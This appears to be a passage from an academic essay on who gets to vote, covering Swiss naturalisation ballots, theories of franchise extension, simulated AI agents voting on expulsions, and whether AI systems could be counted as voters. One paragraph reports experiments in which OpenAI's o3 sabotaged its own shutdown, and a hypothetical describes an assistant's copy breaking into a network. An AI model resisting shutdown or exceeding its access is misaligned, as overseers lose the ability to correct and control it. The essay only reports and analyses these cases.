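On average 37 per cent of voters said no, and about 24 per cent of applications failed. These were the estimated effects of some characteristics, with the others held constant:

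| Applicant | Effect on the "no" share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia | +15 |
| From Turkey | +13 |
| From elsewhere in central or eastern Europe | +6 |
| Has been unemployed | +6 |
| Born in Switzerland | −2 |
| Ten more years of residence | −2 |

The first three rows compare applicants with those from richer countries in northern and western Europe. Applicants from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey were about 30 percentage points more likely to fail than similar applicants from those richer countries. Speaking the local dialect perfectly made no significant difference.

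The gap was almost the same in small and large places. It should have been larger in small ones if voters had learned things about the applicants through gossip that weren't in the leaflets, and this explained the gap. Hainmueller and Hangartner also calculate that a hidden factor could explain the gap only if it predicted the results almost perfectly and was far more common in one group than the other. The true level of discrimination may even be higher, because some people may never have applied for fear of rejection.

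It is unclear whether voters worried about how the newcomers would vote. The municipalities had 4,029 registered voters on average, so one new citizen could hardly have moved the median. Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that about 60 per cent of the gap came from dislike of particular groups and about 40 per cent from voters using origin to guess how well someone had integrated. Opposition to applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia increased after those groups grew quickly in the 1990s. Fear of a future voting bloc could explain that increase, but so could fear for jobs or local customs, equally well.

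In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled against secret ballots on naturalisation. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever turned them down had to give reasons, which thousands of anonymous voters couldn't do. Because of further rulings, many municipalities that had voted by show of hands at citizens' assemblies also passed the decision to their elected councils.

*Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019), a second study, covers about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. It finds that naturalisation rates rose by about 60 per cent after elected councils replaced local citizens in deciding applications. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so applicants couldn't have timed theirs to benefit from the change. The same citizens elected the councils, so admissions rose without any change in the electorate.

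Hainmueller and Hangartner's explanation is that councillors had to justify rejections and courts could overturn them. After an applicant won an appeal, naturalisation rates rose only where politicians made the decisions. That is easier to explain if councillors feared being overruled than if they were simply more welcoming than their voters. The increase was also larger where voters were more hostile to foreigners.

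The right-wing Swiss People's Party proposed reversing the change by letting municipalities return to secret ballots and removing the right to appeal. In 2008, 64 per cent of Swiss voters rejected the proposal.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono (2015), in *Naturalization fosters the long-term political integration of immigrants*, compared immigrants whose citizenship applications had been narrowly approved or rejected. Winning citizenship made them more politically active and better informed years later.

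### Why elites extended the vote

Swiss men were about half the adult population in 1971, but the landowners who controlled many nineteenth-century parliaments were a small minority, so they risked losing control altogether when they let others vote. Jack and Lagunoff contrast two leading explanations of why the landowners did so.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites extended the vote to prevent a revolution. In their model, the poor can revolt successfully only at certain times, and they know that elites will stop sharing the wealth once the danger has passed, even if they promise to continue. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise believable. Handing power to a poorer median voter does the same in Jack and Lagunoff's model. A related model by John Conley and Akram Temimi adds that each excluded person would rather leave the rioting to others, which weakens the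 threat of revolt.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that the conflict is within the elite. In their model, two candidates compete by offering either public goods, such as clean water, or payments to particular voters. When few people can vote, a candidate can win by paying a narrow group, and public goods are neglected. As the electorate grows, the payments have to be spread across too many people, so public goods become the better offer. Members of the elite who lose out under the old system may therefore gain from a wider franchise, even if nobody is threatening them.

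British history offers some support for both explanations. In 1831, riots broke out in Nottingham, Derby and Bristol after the House of Lords rejected a bill to extend the vote, and parliament passed the Reform Act the following year. Growing industrial towns also badly needed sewers and clean water, and they spent heavily on them later in the century. This spending doesn't show which explanation is right, because a government that wanted to calm the poor might also have built sewers.

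Britain extended the vote gradually, which fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the elite extends it to everyone at once. By Jack and Lagunoff's figures, about 2 per cent of the British population could vote in 1830, 3.5 per cent after the 1832 Act, 7.7 per cent after 1867 and 15 per cent after 1884. All men over 21 and women over 30 got the vote in 1918, and women over 21 in 1928. If fear of revolt drove the first reform, winning over the people just below the elite must have been enough to prevent one, since more than 96 per cent of the population still had no vote. Lizzeri and Persico's model covers a single election, so it doesn't explain the long gaps between reforms either. Jack and Lagunoff designed their step-by-step model partly to account for such gaps.

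Neither explanation fits the Swiss vote of 1971 well. Men had little reason to fear a revolution by women, and it's hard to see the shift in Catholic municipalities as a calculation about public goods. Many men seem to have changed their minds about whether women should vote.

### AI agents that vote on whom to remove

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave groups of AI agents the power to expel their own members. The agents were language models that could act in a simulated world. Rehm adapted an existing simulation, GovSim, in which five agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to a limit.

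In each round the agents caught fish, talked and proposed laws, which they wrote as short computer programs. The software first ran each proposal on a copy of the game and showed the voters its immediate effects, including the name of anyone it would remove. If a majority approved, the law took effect and ran again every round. Rehm tested eight models, and in each run a single model played all five agents.

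In the harshest version, the lake's limit fell until it could supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. If the agents cared only about their own survival, four of them should have voted to expel the fifth.

The agents often proposed removals but rarely passed them. In the harshest version, under majority voting and without extra reasoning or resources, they passed two of the 118 bills whose preview named someone to be removed. Agents voted for these bills 6 per cent of the time when they would be removed and only 18 per cent of the time when they would be spared, so self-interest can't fully explain their opposition.

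Across all versions of the experiment, the agents wrote 701 bills that could remove members, and 689 of them (98.3 per cent) named no agent in the code. They used general rules instead, such as removing whoever met some condition. The authors could then find out from the preview whom their rule would remove. This is how they voted on their own bills in the harshest version:

| Type of run | Voted yes when the preview named only others | Voted yes when it named the author |
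|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 39 of 59 (66.1%) | 14 of 74 (18.9%) |
| With extended reasoning | 44 of 47 (93.6%) | 18 of 46 (39.1%) |

Extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, made authors more willing to support their bills in both cases, but the gap remained.

The two columns may contain different kinds of bills. Many of the bills that applied to their own author would have removed several agents at once, and voters might have opposed them for that reason. Rehm therefore ran a separate test that kept the situation fixed and changed only whom the law removed. Without extended reasoning, approval was about 34 percentage points lower when the law removed the voter instead of another agent.

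Another test used a law from one of the runs and varied when the removal would happen. The share of votes in favour was 8.3 per cent when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 54.7 per cent when it would happen only in a later crisis and the ballot named nobody. In the second case, agents were as willing to approve a law that would remove them as one that would remove somebody else. About two thirds of those who saw only a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they hadn't overlooked it.

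One group of five agents came close to the extreme case in Lageschulte and Nishimura's theorem, where a majority leaves a single voter in charge. The group voted 3–2 for a law that removed four of its members, and all three votes in favor came from agents who were removed. The program was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked the agents by how long they had been active. The agents voted this way because they faced starvation, whereas voters in the theorem are trying to move policy closer to their own views.

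The agents did better when they had an option besides expulsion. When Rehm started the harshest version with 100 units in a common treasury, removal bills fell from 147 to 49. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents shared out the reserve. In the reservoir case, renting the water might similarly help the town and the village.

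### What simulated voters can show

The agents' votes depended heavily on a few words in their instructions. When the lake couldn't feed everyone and Rehm added a note about duty to the community, agents approved their own removal 91 per cent of the time. When the note instead told them to look after themselves, they did so 2.5 per cent of the time. Neither figure is good evidence of a settled preference in the models, let alone of how people would behave.

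The models learned from human writing, so any resemblance to human voters may be imitation. Losing a place in a game also differs from losing a livelihood or a country. The experiment is therefore more useful as a source of ideas to test on people than as evidence of how people vote. Researchers could, for instance, ask members of real clubs to vote on a rule for expelling members, and tell only some of them whom it would affect first.

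Rehm's study is somewhat better evidence about AI voters, but only about the eight models it tested in one kind of five-player game. Rehm cautions that larger groups, secret ballots or different voting thresholds might change the results. Whoever writes an AI voter's instructions could greatly influence its vote, and copies of one model may not give independent opinions. In the fixed-law test without extended reasoning, two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each gave the same vote every time Rehm repeated a question.

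### Which predictions the cases support

The cases most clearly support the idea that the result depends on who holds the vote when the question comes up. Swiss men could keep women from voting for as long as most men wanted to, and in Appenzell Innerrhoden it took a court to end the exclusion. The finance votes of 1970 and 1971 also fit the idea that a new electorate wanted different policies, but they don't prove it. Lageschulte and Nishimura expect groups to exclude people by visible characteristics instead of opinions. The naturalisation votes fit this, but the main motive there seems to have been dislike or suspicion rather than a wish to protect a policy.

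The cases count against models in which voters care only about the policies that a new membership would bring. The corollary to Black's theorem implies that men who disagreed on only one issue and considered only the next policy would never have voted to admit women. Since they did, they must have disagreed on more than one issue, looked further ahead or cared about the right to vote itself. Most of the simulated agents also departed from simple self-interest by refusing to expel others even when doing so would have helped them survive themselves.

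The predictions about cycles remain untested. None of these groups repeatedly admitted and expelled the same people, but the Swiss votes were very unlikely to produce the reservoir pattern, in which newcomers vote to undo their own admission. People who apply for citizenship usually want it, and a new citizen who regrets it can give it up without a referendum.

The cases also don't show whether voters reject people they like because they fear whom those people would admit next. The Swiss municipalities were too large for one newcomer to matter much, and the ballots were secret. A better test would follow a small club or partnership through many admissions and record how each member voted and whom they expected the newcomers to support.

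## Whether AI systems could qualify as voters, and how to count them

Rehm's agents could vote because the experimenter gave each of them a vote. No public body is known to have given one to an AI system, and some American states want to rule out even a lesser status. In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids public bodies to grant AI legal personhood, which is the standing to hold legal rights and duties. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that a dozen US states have considered bills of this kind since 2022. They also cite the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which many political and civil organisations endorsed. Its supporters oppose legal personhood for AI systems and don't want developers to build systems that would deserve it.

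Legal personhood wouldn't by itself give AI systems the vote. Companies are legal persons that can own property and go to court, but they can't vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) suggests this is because anyone in charge of several companies would otherwise have several votes.

AI tools that vote on a person's behalf are a separate matter, because they don't change who the voters are. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would read each bill and vote according to the citizen's preferences. A country with a million voters would still have a million votes, each belonging to a human. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing ballots with AI processes, because people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand. That objection concerns how well a tool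 serves human voters, whereas an AI voting in its own right would need its own claim to a vote.

### What an AI would need to qualify

Ludvig Beckman, who defends the all-subjected principle, and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg have set out what an AI system would need to qualify as a voter. They argue that an AI should have a vote if it resembles humans in every respect relevant to democracy. On their account, it would have to be affected by the decision or subject to it, as the all-affected and all-subjected principles respectively require. It would also need patiency, which means having interests that deserve political concern, and agency, the capacity to act and judge politically.

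AI systems easily meet the relational condition. Laws on the use of AI affect them, and even a chess program has interests in the thin sense that it has a goal that events can help or hinder. A virus also has interests in this sense, but no one thinks viruses should have the vote. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore limit the all-affected principle to interests that depend on having a mind.

How much of a mind a being needs for its interests to count is disputed. If only beings who can form and pursue a plan of life have interests that count, the principle excludes children, as present voting laws do. But it also implies that children's interests deserve no political concern at all, which is much harder to accept. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg prefer a lower requirement, the capacity for conscious experience. Children and many animals meet it, and a future AI would too if it became conscious.

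The all-subjected principle is about agency instead, and whom it includes depends on what counts as being subject to the law. On one reading, a being is subject to the law if it has legal duties, which requires only legal personhood. Legislators can grant personhood to almost anything. Rivers in India and New Zealand have it. A statute could then add an AI to the electorate, whatever its abilities. A law denying AI systems personhood, like Utah's, would exclude them from the group whose members could claim a vote on that law. Somebody would again have to make a decision, here about legal personhood, before the electorate could be determined.

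A stricter reading applies the principle only to those who can both comply with the law and recognise its authority as legitimate. Most people avoid both murder and jumping off tall buildings, but they obey the law against murder at least partly because they think they ought to obey it. An AI that adjusted its behaviour only to avoid penalties would be treating the law as a mere danger, like the fall from a building, and it would need moral judgement to recognise the law's authority as legitimate.

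Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither principle rules out AI voters, but it is uncertain whether any AI will ever meet all the conditions. They think a plausible account requires a voter to have both interests and agency. A machine that could suffer but not reason morally would have interests but no agency, like an infant. If it could reason morally but felt nothing, it would have agency but lack the relevant interests.

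Their example of existing AI is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, and AI systems have changed a great deal since it was built. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think today's language models can already analyse moral questions well, but act on this understanding too inconsistently to count as moral agents. They also argue that this inconsistency is not comparable to a person's moral lapses.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject the idea that a voter must be conscious. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's political definition of a person, someone with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling anything, so a machine that had both would be a full member of society on Rawls's terms. They don't believe that present systems have these capacities or that future ones will acquire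 them by accident, but they think developers may soon be able to build them in.

The two accounts therefore disagree about a machine that reasons morally but feels nothing. If a vote is meant to protect its holder from harm, it is hard to see what such a machine would use one for. But the machine may have as good a claim as anybody if a vote recognises its holder as a partner in making fair rules.

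### Would excluding a human-like AI wrong it?

The case for giving AI systems the vote is clearest for an AI that is almost human. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Scientific evidence strongly suggests that she is conscious, and she thinks at least as well as an ordinary adult. She is subject to laws and economic rules like everyone else, but she can't vote, own property or sign a contract. The company also stops her from developing political opinions, in case they annoy customers. Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment wrongs her, because rational agents with her abilities have a significant interest in helping to decide the arrangements that affect them.

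The company could appoint an officer to defend Emma's interests. Bradley and Saad think this may be necessary but is far from enough, since most of the rules that shape her life come from outside the company, and the company can't ensure that she is properly represented everywhere customers use her. In David Miller's example, job candidates deserve a fair hearing but no seat on the interview panel. They are still better off than Emma, who can't vote on anything, because they can vote as citizens on employment law.

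The story assumes that Emma has a mind much like ours, which is most of what people dispute about AI. Bradley and Saad reply that even a 1 per cent chance that she has interests comparable to a human's would mean that the company must justify how it treats her.

That reply works better for pain than for votes. If a company spares Emma pain and she turns out to feel nothing, the company loses some time and money. But if a country gives the vote to a thousand Emmas who turn out to have no interests, they may outvote people who do. A small chance that an AI matters is therefore a stronger reason to protect it than to give it the vote.

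The philosopher Jeff Sebo, interviewed in *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a decision must consider, from participants, who help to make it. He also asks whether a being that is less likely to matter should have a vote that counts for less. If each of the thousand Emmas had a vote weighted at 1 per cent, together they would have ten votes. But Sebo worries about who would set the weights, since humans and AI systems might each rate their own kind more highly.

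Opponents of AI suffrage often deny that an AI could have the relevant properties. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Pope Leo XIV, who writes in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), that artificial intelligences have neither consciousness nor a moral conscience and can't bear responsibility for what they do. If this were true of every possible system, no AI could meet either of Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg's further conditions. The claim is much easier to defend for present systems than for Emma.

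Other opponents fear what AI voters would do to democracy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree that admitting artificial persons would bring instability, but they deny that this justifies a test of sentience that a machine could never pass. They think existing principles of justice suit beings who are mortal and roughly equal in power, so rather than simply giving AI systems human rights, they want political philosophers to work out new principles before anybody builds an artificial person.

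People may keep disagreeing about consciousness for a long time. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) argue that society should keep deliberating. People who disagree about whether an AI is conscious might still agree on some policies for it, or reach compromises. They admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain. Its pace would matter a great deal here, because AI systems have no vote while humans decide whether to include them. The villagers outside the town had no vote on their inclusion either, though nobody doubted that they had opinions.

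### Voters who can copy themselves

A country that admitted AI voters would still have to count them. Humans are easy to count because each has one body. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that an artificial person could split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, restore itself from an earlier copy and survive indefinitely. They see no clear answer to how many votes such an entity should have.

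Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a future with conscious AI systems that companies or governments could mass-produce. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds could become far more numerous than humans. Society would then have to give up democracy, modify it, or accept that humans would be a tiny minority of the electorate. Shulman and Bostrom also endorse a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that whether a mind runs on neurons or chips makes no moral difference if its abilities and experiences are the same. They therefore can't avoid this choice by counting digital minds for less just because they are digital.

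AI voters could quickly become a majority if each copy could vote. Suppose there are 5 billion human voters and one AI voter, and every AI voter copies itself once a month. AI voters would outnumber humans after 33 doublings, which would take less than three years. Human populations take decades to double, and a newborn human can't vote for many years.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise over resources, under which humans and digital minds could both do well. Votes are harder to share this way. One per cent of a very rich world's resources might support every human in comfort, but 1 per cent of the votes would not protect humans from whoever held the other 99. Bostrom and Shulman warn more generally, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), that applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate.

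### Counting one model with a thousand copies

It can already be unclear how many AI systems took part in an event. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult AI systems from other companies, and in the process one of them breaks into a defence contractor's network. It is hard to say which AI did it, or whether there were eighteen assistants or one.

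Suppose that a company has trained one model and is running 1,000 copies of it. The copies work in 40 teams of 25, and each team keeps a single memory that all its members read and add to. Five registered companies, run by the AI systems themselves, employ eight teams each. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who wanted to draw up an electoral roll could count in at least four ways:

| One vote for each | Votes | How to get more votes without changing anyone's mind |
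|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Release a slightly altered version |
| Running copy | 1,000 | Rent more computers |
| Continuing memory | 40 | Duplicate the memories |
| Legal person | 5 | Register more companies |

The choice of how to count AI systems can decide an election. Suppose only 300 of 1,000 existing voters support an option. If each running copy counted as a voter and all the copies voted for that option, it could win. Under the other three ways of counting, the AI systems would have far too few votes to change the result.

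Giving one vote to the model would stop anybody from gaining votes by copying it. But the teams may have had years of different experience, and they may disagree. Somebody would have to decide how the 1,000 copies settle on one vote, and a majority vote among them would raise the same counting problem again. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the relevant unit is the original version, each customised version or each conversation. A model that receives small updates every week may share almost nothing with its first version after a few years.

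One option is to give each running copy of an AI system a vote, as if it were a person. The number of votes then depends on how much computing power somebody can pay for. An owner could start 10,000 copies on the morning of an election and delete them that evening. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy for emulated human minds, pointed out that this rule would put heavy pressure on society either to restrict copying or to deny most copies a vote.

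Many copies of an AI system might not qualify as voters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a copy which runs for a few minutes might be sentient but could hardly be a person, because Rawls's capacities belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life. If a copy had to last for years to qualify, a state would also have to decide whether a paused AI keeps its vote, as a sleeping human does. If a paused AI lost its vote, its owner could disenfranchise it by pausing it. If it kept its vote, the owner could store thousands of voters cheaply and restart them for elections.

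*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers tying each individual to a particular piece of hardware, but the same hardware may run several models. It also considers measuring computation, which avoids having to identify individuals. That measure may help to estimate how much thinking AI systems do, but it would be a poor basis for votes because anyone who bought more chips would get more votes, much as richer taxpayers did in Prussia.

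Continuing memory comes closer to what makes a human the same person from year to year. Arbel and colleagues draw on John Locke's idea that mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the right way. On this view, the 25 copies in a team are more like parts of one mind than like 25 voters.

If someone duplicates an AI voter's memory, both versions remember registering to vote, and neither has a better claim to be the original. A state might make them share a single vote, which would remove the incentive to copy. This seems fair right after the split, but twenty years later the two may have different jobs, friends and opinions. A mind that came from ten successive splits would have 1/1,024 of a vote, whereas human children don't have to divide their parents' votes. Merging causes the opposite problem, since two voters who combine their memories would lose a vote.

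Legal persons are the easiest to count, because a public registry can list them. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for AI systems, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, using a secure digital certificate to sign its contracts and spend its money. An AI system that shared control with others that had different goals would risk losing the company's money. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect each A-corp to end up as a group with common goals, which courts could punish or reward as a unit.

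The A-corp was designed to settle who is liable for harm, and it would work badly as a voter. A person who owned 100 A-corps might control 100 votes. Giving every company a vote would also encourage a group with common goals to split into as many companies as it could register, whereas the group has good reason to stay in one company if a company is only a way to hold money.

AI systems should also be counted differently for liability than for voting. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins who care equally about each other's success. Punishing one of them would achieve nothing while the other prospered, so a court should treat them as a single agent. But human twins each get a vote, even if they want the same things.

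One way to decide how to count AI systems might be to look at how they treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted did so more often after reading that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The models may also have been responding to the dramatic wording, so the result is weak evidence about what counts as one AI.

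Sebo thinks the right count depends on what voting is for. If its purpose is to find the truth, extra identical copies add nothing. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently, and 1,001 copies that always agree are right no more often than one of them. If the purpose is to add up preferences, a thousand copies with separate interests should have a thousand votes, even if they all agree.

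### Voters whose preferences a company sets

Even a perfect count of AI voters wouldn't settle whose opinions their votes expressed. Emma's makers watch her thoughts and remove the ones they don't want. When she begins to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, they delete the belief. A company that could do this to 1,000 voters could control their votes without persuading or bribing them.

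Developers already influence what their systems say about AI rights. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow written rules for their behaviour, includes sample answers to the question of whether AI systems should eventually get voting rights. The answer marked as good is that they should remain tools and lack the experiences and moral agency that would justify a vote. The answer marked as bad is that they should get limited voting rights first and full participation later. Training could just as easily reward the opposite answer. Sebo makes a similar point about consciousness, which companies have trained many chatbots to deny. Whether a chatbot says it wants to vote is therefore little evidence of whether it has a claim to vote.

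Consent has the same weakness. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft from a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its designers made it want nothing more than to fly into the sun and collect data, and it is delighted with its mission. Bradley and Saad doubt that this delight would make the mission acceptable, partly because the probe never had a chance to reflect on its values and change them. They add that Emma couldn't have consented to the process that produced her consent. An AI built to approve of the government that enfranchised it would be similar.

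Human voters don't choose their upbringing either, and parents and schools try to pass on their politics. But children argue back, and no parent can edit a grown child's opinions or produce a thousand more children who hold them. Rawls's second capacity, which includes being able to revise one's conception of the good, offers a way to mark the difference. An electoral law could require an AI voter to be able to change its mind in ways its developer didn't choose and couldn't reverse.

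Such a rule would exclude Emma, whose makers have given her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. She would lose her vote because of what they did to her, and any company could keep its systems off the roll in the same way. Without the rule, a company that wanted more votes could build voters who never changed their minds.

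## A vote on AI policy that would create AI voters

Suppose a country has agreed which AI systems can qualify as voters and how to count them, and must now decide how many to create. It has 100 million human voters and no AI voters. Under option P it would stay that way. Option L is a limited programme that would create 30 million AI voters, and option U is a larger one that would create 200 million, including the same 30 million. Every AI voter would want as many AI voters as possible. (The numbers are invented, and all vote counts in this example are in millions.)

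| Voters | Number | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 45 | P, L, U |
| Humans | 30 | L, P, U |
| Humans | 25 | U, L, P |
| AI voters | 0 under P, 30 under L, 200 under U | U, L, P |

If only humans vote, L wins, beating P by 55–45 and U by 75–25. Their preferences are single-peaked on the line from no AI voters to 200 million, and the median human wants the limited programme. The other two electorates see it differently:

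| Who votes | L against P | L against U | P against U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 million voters under P | 55–45 | 75–25 | 75–25 |
| The 130 million voters under L | 85–45 | 75–55 | 75–55 |
| The 300 million voters under U | 255–45 | 75–225 | 75–225 |

L and U are self-endorsing, but P is not, because a majority of humans would prefer L to P. U would be self-endorsing even if every human ranked it last, because under U, AI voters outnumber humans two to one.

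The country could instead use a single roll of everyone who would be a voter under at least one option. None of the AI voters exist yet, so somebody would have to predict their votes. The roll has 300 million names, and U beats L by 225 million votes to 75 million. If officials take U off the ballot, the roll shrinks to 130 million and L beats P by 85 million to 45 million. Supporters of U therefore only have to get it onto the ballot, because doing so adds enough voters to the roll for U to win.

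Choosing the option with the highest approval among its own voters doesn't give a clear answer either, because the result depends on how many options people approve of. If they approve of their top two, L scores 100 per cent and the others 75. If they approve only of their favourite, U scores 75 per cent, P 45 and L about 23, so L goes from first to last even though nobody has changed their ranking.

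### If the limited programme grows

L leads U by 50 million votes among humans, so L would lose its majority once it had more than 50 million AI voters. If their number started at 30 million and grew by 10 per cent a year, that would happen in the sixth year. If it doubled every month instead, that would take about three weeks.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, recommends setting rules in advance for how agents may copy themselves, because they replicate too fast for anyone to consider each case. The rules would require every copy to be registered when it is created, and could oblige registered agents to report unregistered ones. The country would then know how many AI voters it had, but it would still need a limit to keep the number below 50 million.

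Now suppose that everyone expects L to grow past that point. The 30 million humans who like L best realise that it would lead to U, which they like least, so they vote for P instead, and P beats L by 75–25. The founders of the small club kept it small for the same reason. Yet 55 million of the 100 million humans would have preferred a limited programme that stayed limited to P.

The 25 million humans who want U also lose, because P is their last choice. Like Dov in the reading club, they can't credibly promise not to support U later.

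P can win even if most of L's supporters aren't worried. It already has 45 million votes, so it needs just over 5 million more, or about one in six of the people who like L best. Suppose one of them gives L a value of 1, P a value of 0.6 and U a value of 0. If L might turn into U almost at once, she switches to P when she puts the chance of this above 40 per cent. She may prefer P even if the change would come later. Suppose L would certainly last six years before U replaced it, and she gives each year 95 per cent of the weight of the year before. The six years of L are then worth about 0.26 to her (1 − 0.95⁶), which is less than the 0.6 she gives P.

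### AI voters with other opinions

All this assumes that the AI voters agree. If their opinions split 45–30–25, as human opinions do, L gets the same percentages in every electorate. Even with 200 million AI voters, L would beat U by 225 million to 75 million, the reverse of the original result. Only L would be self-endorsing, and nobody would need to fear its growth.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), like *One Person, One Bot*, describes AI agents that could vote on their owners' behalf and might share their opinions in this way. If the agents also had their own votes, the result would depend on how the agents were distributed. Two agents for every human would leave the percentages unchanged, but giving eight to each of the 25 million people who want U, and none to anybody else, would produce the original 225–75 victory for U.

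AI voters might also disagree with one another. Suppose they all rank P last, but only a share s of them prefers U to L. For U to be self-endorsing, it needs

25 + 200s ≥ 75 + 200(1 − s),

which means that s must be at least 62.5 per cent. If L's programme grows to N million AI voters, U overtakes it when (2s − 1)N > 50. The more evenly the AI voters split, the more of them it takes:

| AI voters who prefer U to L | Number above which U beats L |
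|---|---|
| 100% | 50 million |
| 90% | 62.5 million |
| 75% | 100 million |
| 60% | 250 million |
| 50% | No number is enough |

Developers might decide these opinions. If companies made all the AI voters, up to 200 million of them, as apolitical as Emma in Bradley and Saad's story, and the AIs all abstained, humans would decide the result in all three electorates, and only L would pass.

Or developers might train AI voters to oppose votes for AI. If all of them ranked P first and U last, humans would choose L by 55–45. The electorate, now including the AI voters, would then vote 75–55 to return to P. Humans, again the only voters, would choose L again. This is the reservoir cycle, which occurs whenever more than 20 million of L's 30 million AI voters prefer P to L.

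A company's power depends heavily on which programme wins. Under L, control of all 30 million AI voters would not be enough to replace L with U if human opinion stayed the same. Under U, a company that controlled more than 150 million of the 200 million AI voters could decide every vote, whatever humans wanted. U could then be self-endorsing only because its makers approved of it.

| AI voters' opinions | Self-endorsing options | Winner on the roll of 300 million |
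|---|---|---|
| All rank U, L, P | L and U | U |
| Split like human opinions | L | L |
| Half rank U, L, P and half rank L, U, P | L | L |
| All abstain | L | L |
| All rank P, L, U | None | P |

P fails the test in every row because its electorate is always the same 100 million humans, and 55 million of them prefer L. U passes only in the first row. The argument for voting for P out of fear of U also depends on the AI voters leaning strongly towards U.

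However, human opinion could be quite different. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast attitudes to digital minds, meaning AI systems or brain simulations capable of experience. The median forecast was that 50 per cent of citizens would support basic protection from harm, and 30 per cent would support further civil rights. Fifty of the 67 respondents answered these questions, and their estimates varied widely. Civil rights needn't include the vote, so support for AI voters could be even lower.

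Suppose only 30 million of the 100 million humans preferred L to P. L would lose 70–30 among humans, and P would be self-endorsing. L would still lose, 70–60, with the votes of its own 30 million AI voters. But U would pass as before if all the AI voters still wanted it. P and U would then each have the support of the voters they produced, as in the case of the town that keeps out villagers who want to join.

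### Who votes in proposals for democratic control of AI

Recent proposals for democratic control of AI mostly concern how to combine human opinions about it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should consent to, including limits on what AI systems may do. Its model starts with a fixed, finite set of voters. Each voter ranks the options and says which are acceptable, and a rule then excludes options for lack of support, to protect a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

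Which minority gets protection depends on the roll. Under one of their rules, the disapproval veto core, a group S out of n voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and rank more than a share 1 − |S|/n of the options above it. With three options, a group that ranks one last prefers two thirds of the options to it, so the group needs more than a third of the voters to block that option. Suppose each voter approves of their top two options. On the human roll, the 75 million who rank U last can easily block it. On the roll of 300 million, the same people are only a quarter of the voters and can't block U, while the other 225 million can block P. Even if all 100 million humans ranked U last, they would be exactly a third of the voters, one vote short of blocking it.

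L survives on both rolls because everybody ranks it first or second. But Dong and colleagues intend their rules to narrow the choice and leave the final decision to a later stage. That decision would be between P and L on the human roll and between L and U on the larger roll.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call for collective decisions throughout the development of an AI system, from whether to build it to which data and training objectives to use. They define stakeholders as all affected actors, often including the general public, and allow different groups to have different weight in these decisions at different stages. They want people to set these weights democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advice, so that technical arguments can't override public opinion.

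This is more flexible than using one electorate for every question, but somebody has to choose the council, which brings back Whelan's regress. The first decision, whether to build the system, may also determine who is affected. Bachmann and colleagues treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns stakeholders' preferences into a result. In that role, an AI helps combine votes and doesn't need a vote of its own. But if an AI system had interests, a definition covering all affected actors would seem to include it.

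A similar question arises for *The Right to AI* (2025), which defends citizens' right to deliberate on how AI systems use data and what their algorithms are meant to achieve. One of its arguments appeals to a form of the all-affected principle, which supports giving humans a say in all three options but doesn't by itself justify leaving out AI systems with interests at stake.

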